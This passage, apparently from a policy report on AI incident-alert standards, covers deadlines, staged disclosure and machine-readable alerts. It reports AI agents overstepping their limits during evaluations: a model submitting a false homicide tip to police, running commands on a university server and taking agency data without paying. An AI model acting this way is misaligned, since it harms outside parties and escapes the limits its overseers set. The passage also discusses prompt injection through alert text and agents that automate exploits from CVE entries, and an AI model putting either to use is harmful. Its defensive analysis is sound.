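A steward could publish a separate format for each of the agent's roles. Each would be shorter, and a company reporting a prompt-injection flaw wouldn't have to answer questions about an attacker's identity. Existing bodies could also divide the work, with the owners of CSAF handling subverted agents, the owners of STIX handling attackers' agents, and somebody else handling control incidents. OpenAI has already moved some way in this direction. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported in September that the company had introduced its own framework for misalignment and disclosed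 six more incidents.

Separate formats would often force an author to choose one before knowing what happened. Hugging Face would have used the format for attackers' agents on 16 July. Five days later the event would have belonged in the format for control incidents, so someone would have had to withdraw the first alert and issue another. Software that had stored the first alert might never have found the second. The "s1ngularity" attack involved both subverted and attacking agents, so its author would have needed two formats from the start.

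Sidhu and colleagues note that conflicting definitions cause friction because someone eventually has to reconcile them, but several ways of classifying the same incident can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. That favours a single format with one set of definitions and three profiles, each with its own required fields, as CSAF already does for different kinds of document.

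| Profile | Fields that must have more than "unknown" when the author runs the agent or model |
|---|---|
| Attacker uses an agent | Model version, techniques, measure of automation |
| Attacker subverts an agent | Affected versions, permissions needed, trials and successes |
| Agent acts uninstructed | Model version, original instructions, limits in force |

An author could then add or change a profile in a revision and keep the same identifier.

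A single format would take longer to agree on because it has to satisfy software makers, threat analysts and the people who study misbehaving models, and these groups use different vocabularies. The steward could reduce the delay by publishing the common fields with the profile for subverted agents first, because CSAF already covers much of what that profile needs. The "kind of event" field should include all three roles from the first version, even while two profiles are unfinished. Otherwise people writing early alerts would put control incidents in the wrong category, and somebody would have to reclassify them by hand later.

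## When to publish, to whom, and whether alerts help attackers

A standard also needs deadlines and an order in which people receive the alert, because even an alert with all twelve fields filled in can come too late or miss the people who need it. The deadlines and the order depend partly on how much a published alert helps attackers.

### Three intervals in one incident

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

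| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From event to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 |
| From detection to private notice | 28 September to 7 October | 9 |
| From notice to publication | 7 to 9 October | 2 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection. If Anthropic had told them as soon as it found the tip, they would have waited 72 days instead of 81. The police were unlikely to find the tip themselves, because it had gone to spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

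A standard can most easily shorten the second interval. Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), says it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". But a first notice didn't need a complete review. The police needed the text of the tip and the time it arrived, and Anthropic could have explained the cause later. (Anthropic dates its notice to 8 October and the police to 7 October, perhaps because the two sides met on the 8th. With a 72-hour deadline, a difference like that could decide whether a company had complied.)

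A standard can do less to improve detection, though one company's alert can help another find a similar incident sooner. Anthropic built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. A developer who reads a good description of those cases can search their own logs for the same behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases, including the tip and the visa applications. In other cases, one model ran commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed, and another took data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

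Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That makes sense for a server with an unrepaired flaw, but it matters less for a tip form that worked as intended. The police identified themselves anyway, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports their statement, which named the website. Because a victim may reveal what the publisher withholds, the two should agree in advance on what each will disclose.

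### What each deadline counts from

The existing deadlines are hard to compare because they start from different events.

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | No common limit; Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a fix, and the CERT Coordination Center 45 | The finder reports the flaw to the maker |
| CVE record | 24 hours recommended, 72 hours required | An authority makes the identifier public |
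| SAFE (draft) | 72 hours to customers, 4 business days to the exchange, 30 days to the public | The first alarm or the confirmed cause, depending on how one reads the rule |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
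| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, 14 days for a final report on a flaw | The maker learns of the exploitation; for the final report, a remedy becomes available |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | The company reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays |

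None of these laws clearly covers the Philadelphia tip, which was false and injured nobody. If they had covered it and Anthropic had counted from 28 September, the deadlines would have been 1 October for a 72-hour notice, 2 October for SAFE's confidential report, 13 October for California and 28 October for SAFE's public report. Anthropic would have missed the first two and comfortably met the others.

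Most of these deadlines start only when the company learns something, which again favours a company that rarely checks its logs. Coordinated disclosure avoids this because the deadline starts when an outsider sends a report. An alert standard could likewise start an AI company's deadline when a victim sends the company evidence that its agent was involved, such as a server name, even if its own staff have noticed nothing.

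The White House has asked for faster reporting. On the day Anthropic published its report, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration was taking a more active stance. According to Hoefer, the government's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. An immediate deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one only if everyone agrees on when the clock starts. It could sensibly start when a company has good reason to think its agent affected somebody else's system, even if nobody yet knows why.

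### Open alerts and closed exchanges

Public alerts reach organisations that cannot join an exchange, such as small clinics, and are easier for them to use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that exchanges often pass on large volumes of data with little analysis or context, which small teams struggle to turn into detections. Whoever writes a public alert has usually done that analysis already.

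Members of a closed exchange can share more than a public alert can include. An AI company's evidence may include chat logs, which contain private information about the attacker's targets and sometimes about innocent customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research that found trust among members to be one of the most important conditions for sharing. A small, selected group can also more easily agree on rules for handling data and check where the data came from. Banks have used a tiered arrangement, with a special group for the largest institutions inside their wider sharing centre.

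A company can share different parts of the same alert privately and publicly. Another AI company can use the email addresses behind a banned account to look for the same attacker among its own users, while a clinic needs to know what to install or switch off. But a company may share the full version with a few partners and then feel little urgency about publishing the public one. A standard should therefore set a publication date for anything shared privately that contains advice outsiders could act on.

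### Does publication arm attackers?

The strongest early evidence that publishing alerts helps attackers came from a 2024 experiment. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. At that time, an agent's success depended mostly on having the published text.

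Turning a description into an attack has since become cheap. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of agents that started from a CVE entry, recreated the vulnerable software and tried to produce a working exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each, so a criminal could afford to try every new entry on the day it appears.

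But agents have also become better at working without a description. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models could barely complete apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023. By spring 2026 they could complete almost all of those and up to 73% of expert-level tasks. In April, two models completed a simulated 32-step intrusion of a small, weakly defended network. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated network, which had no planted way in but also no active defenders.

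These results weaken the case for secrecy against the best-equipped attackers. If an agent can find a flaw by itself, hiding the description means the attacker needs some extra time and computing power, but it leaves the defender without a warning. Secrecy still helps somewhat against attackers with weaker models or little money, but less once a fix is out, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

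Laboratory tests measure what agents can do, not how often real attackers wait for an alert. In 2025, the security firm VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws. For about 29% of them, the evidence dated from the day the CVE record appeared or earlier, so publication could hardly have helped those attackers much. For the other 71%, the evidence came later, but this doesn't prove that the records caused the attacks, partly because defenders look harder for attacks on a flaw once it has a name.

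### The PHP leak of October 2026

In October, details of two flaws in PHP leaked before the fix was out, providing an accidental test of secrecy. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The dates below come mainly from *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

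| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The PHP team opens a private advisory after researchers report a flaw |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak through a forum post, screenshots and a short video |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix a day early |
| 22 October | The planned release date |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempt to 17 October, three days before the leak, so the leak cannot explain it. Somebody had either found a flaw independently or learned of it from someone who already knew. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the security firm first saw a suspicious request on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix.

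Publication probably helped attackers too. Requests of a second type reached OffSeq's decoy servers about two hours and twenty minutes after the release, and Arghire reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. However, OffSeq's decoys only imitated real servers, so they could record attempted attacks but not successful ones. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against another researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

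For the day between the leak and the fix, defenders had a frightening rumour and poor instructions. Daubois writes that the most repeated advice was to change a setting that helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary measure that the official advisory put first, which was for the other flaw. People who were not in on the secret could not check the advice against the advisory until PHP published it.

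InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day the fix was released working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. Operators with a good inventory could have answered the first question quickly from a machine-readable list of affected products.

One of the flaws had already been secret for a longer period. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation found it in 2024, but the fix stalled for months. The foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. A fixed publication deadline might have forced somebody to find the money in 2024. It might also have forced the foundation to announce a flaw in most of the world's websites before a fix was ready, which is why deadlines usually allow exceptions.

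### Staged release and the people it leaves out

The usual compromise is staged release. The finder first tells whoever can fix the problem, then large defenders such as cloud companies and national response teams, and then the public. Technical details that would help an attacker may follow weeks later. Each stage lets defenders protect many people before the next one reveals the problem to more attackers.

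Staged disclosure disadvantages everyone outside the early stages. A large hosting company may have protected its servers before a shop that runs its own website hears of the flaw. If the secret leaks, attackers and insiders both know more than the shop does. A leak also becomes more likely the longer the secret is kept and the more people know it. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 50 leaks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200 organisations, it is 87%. The true risk for any one organisation is unknown, but PHP's secret lasted less than eight weeks before it came out in several places on the same day.

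Two rules would reduce the harm. The author should write the public alert before sending the first private warning, and include temporary measures for people who cannot yet install a fix. She should also name the events that would end the secrecy early, such as a leak or a confirmed attack. PHP brought its release forward, but defenders still spent a day without the official advice.

Staged publication also suits some events better than others. There is good reason to wait when an agent has an unrepaired flaw or when a hidden instruction still works against many customers' agents. When a criminal is already using an agent against known weaknesses, the author should publish at once. Once a company has stopped an agent that acted without instructions, the only detail worth delaying is usually a flaw that the agent found while escaping.

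### When software reads the alert

Speed is the best reason to let software act on alerts. An alert left unread overnight may be useless by morning against intrusions as fast as those the FBI described. A defender's agent could read the alert within seconds, compare it with the software and permissions in use, and change a setting.

That agent also gives attackers a new target. They could forge an alert that tells it to install a malicious "update". They could also poison a genuine alert, because alerts often quote text that attackers wrote, such as file names, and an alert about a prompt injection may quote the hidden instruction. In the invented invoice case, an agent that read the quoted text carelessly could follow the instruction the alert was warning about. An attacker could also add a harmless address to a shared list, so that hospitals block their own laboratory's website.

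Digital signatures let readers detect forged alerts. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the alert's exact contents, and the reader's software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a character, the check fails. CSAF already requires signatures from publishers that want its "trusted provider" status. But a signature proves only who issued the alert and that nobody altered it. A signed alert that quotes a dangerous instruction or contains an honest mistake would still pass the check.

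Defending against poisoned text instead requires keeping data and instructions strictly apart. Ordinary software can read the fixed fields and reject anything unexpected, such as a sentence in a version-number field. If a language model must read the free text, it should have no tools and return only values of an agreed type. Another program then decides what to do with those values.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model planned the work from the user's request alone, a second read the untrusted text without access to tools, and ordinary software controlled where each piece of data could go. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, the system completed 77% of tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That drop is modest, though the tasks didn't involve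 security alerts. The design also can't check whether a value is true, so it would still pass along the laboratory's address as hostile.

People therefore still need to approve some actions, but asking them about everything would lose the speed that was the reason for using an agent. Staff who receive a hundred requests a day will also start approving them without reading. It makes more sense to require approval according to how hard an action is to undo. For the invoice flaw, software could check the maker's signature and immediately start requiring approval for every payment, since the worst result is a morning of delays in the accounts department. A person should approve the installation of version 2.4, because a malicious or faulty update could do more harm than the invoices. Blocking an address falls between the two, so the software might check that the hospital doesn't depend on the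 address, block it for an hour, and ask someone to confirm.
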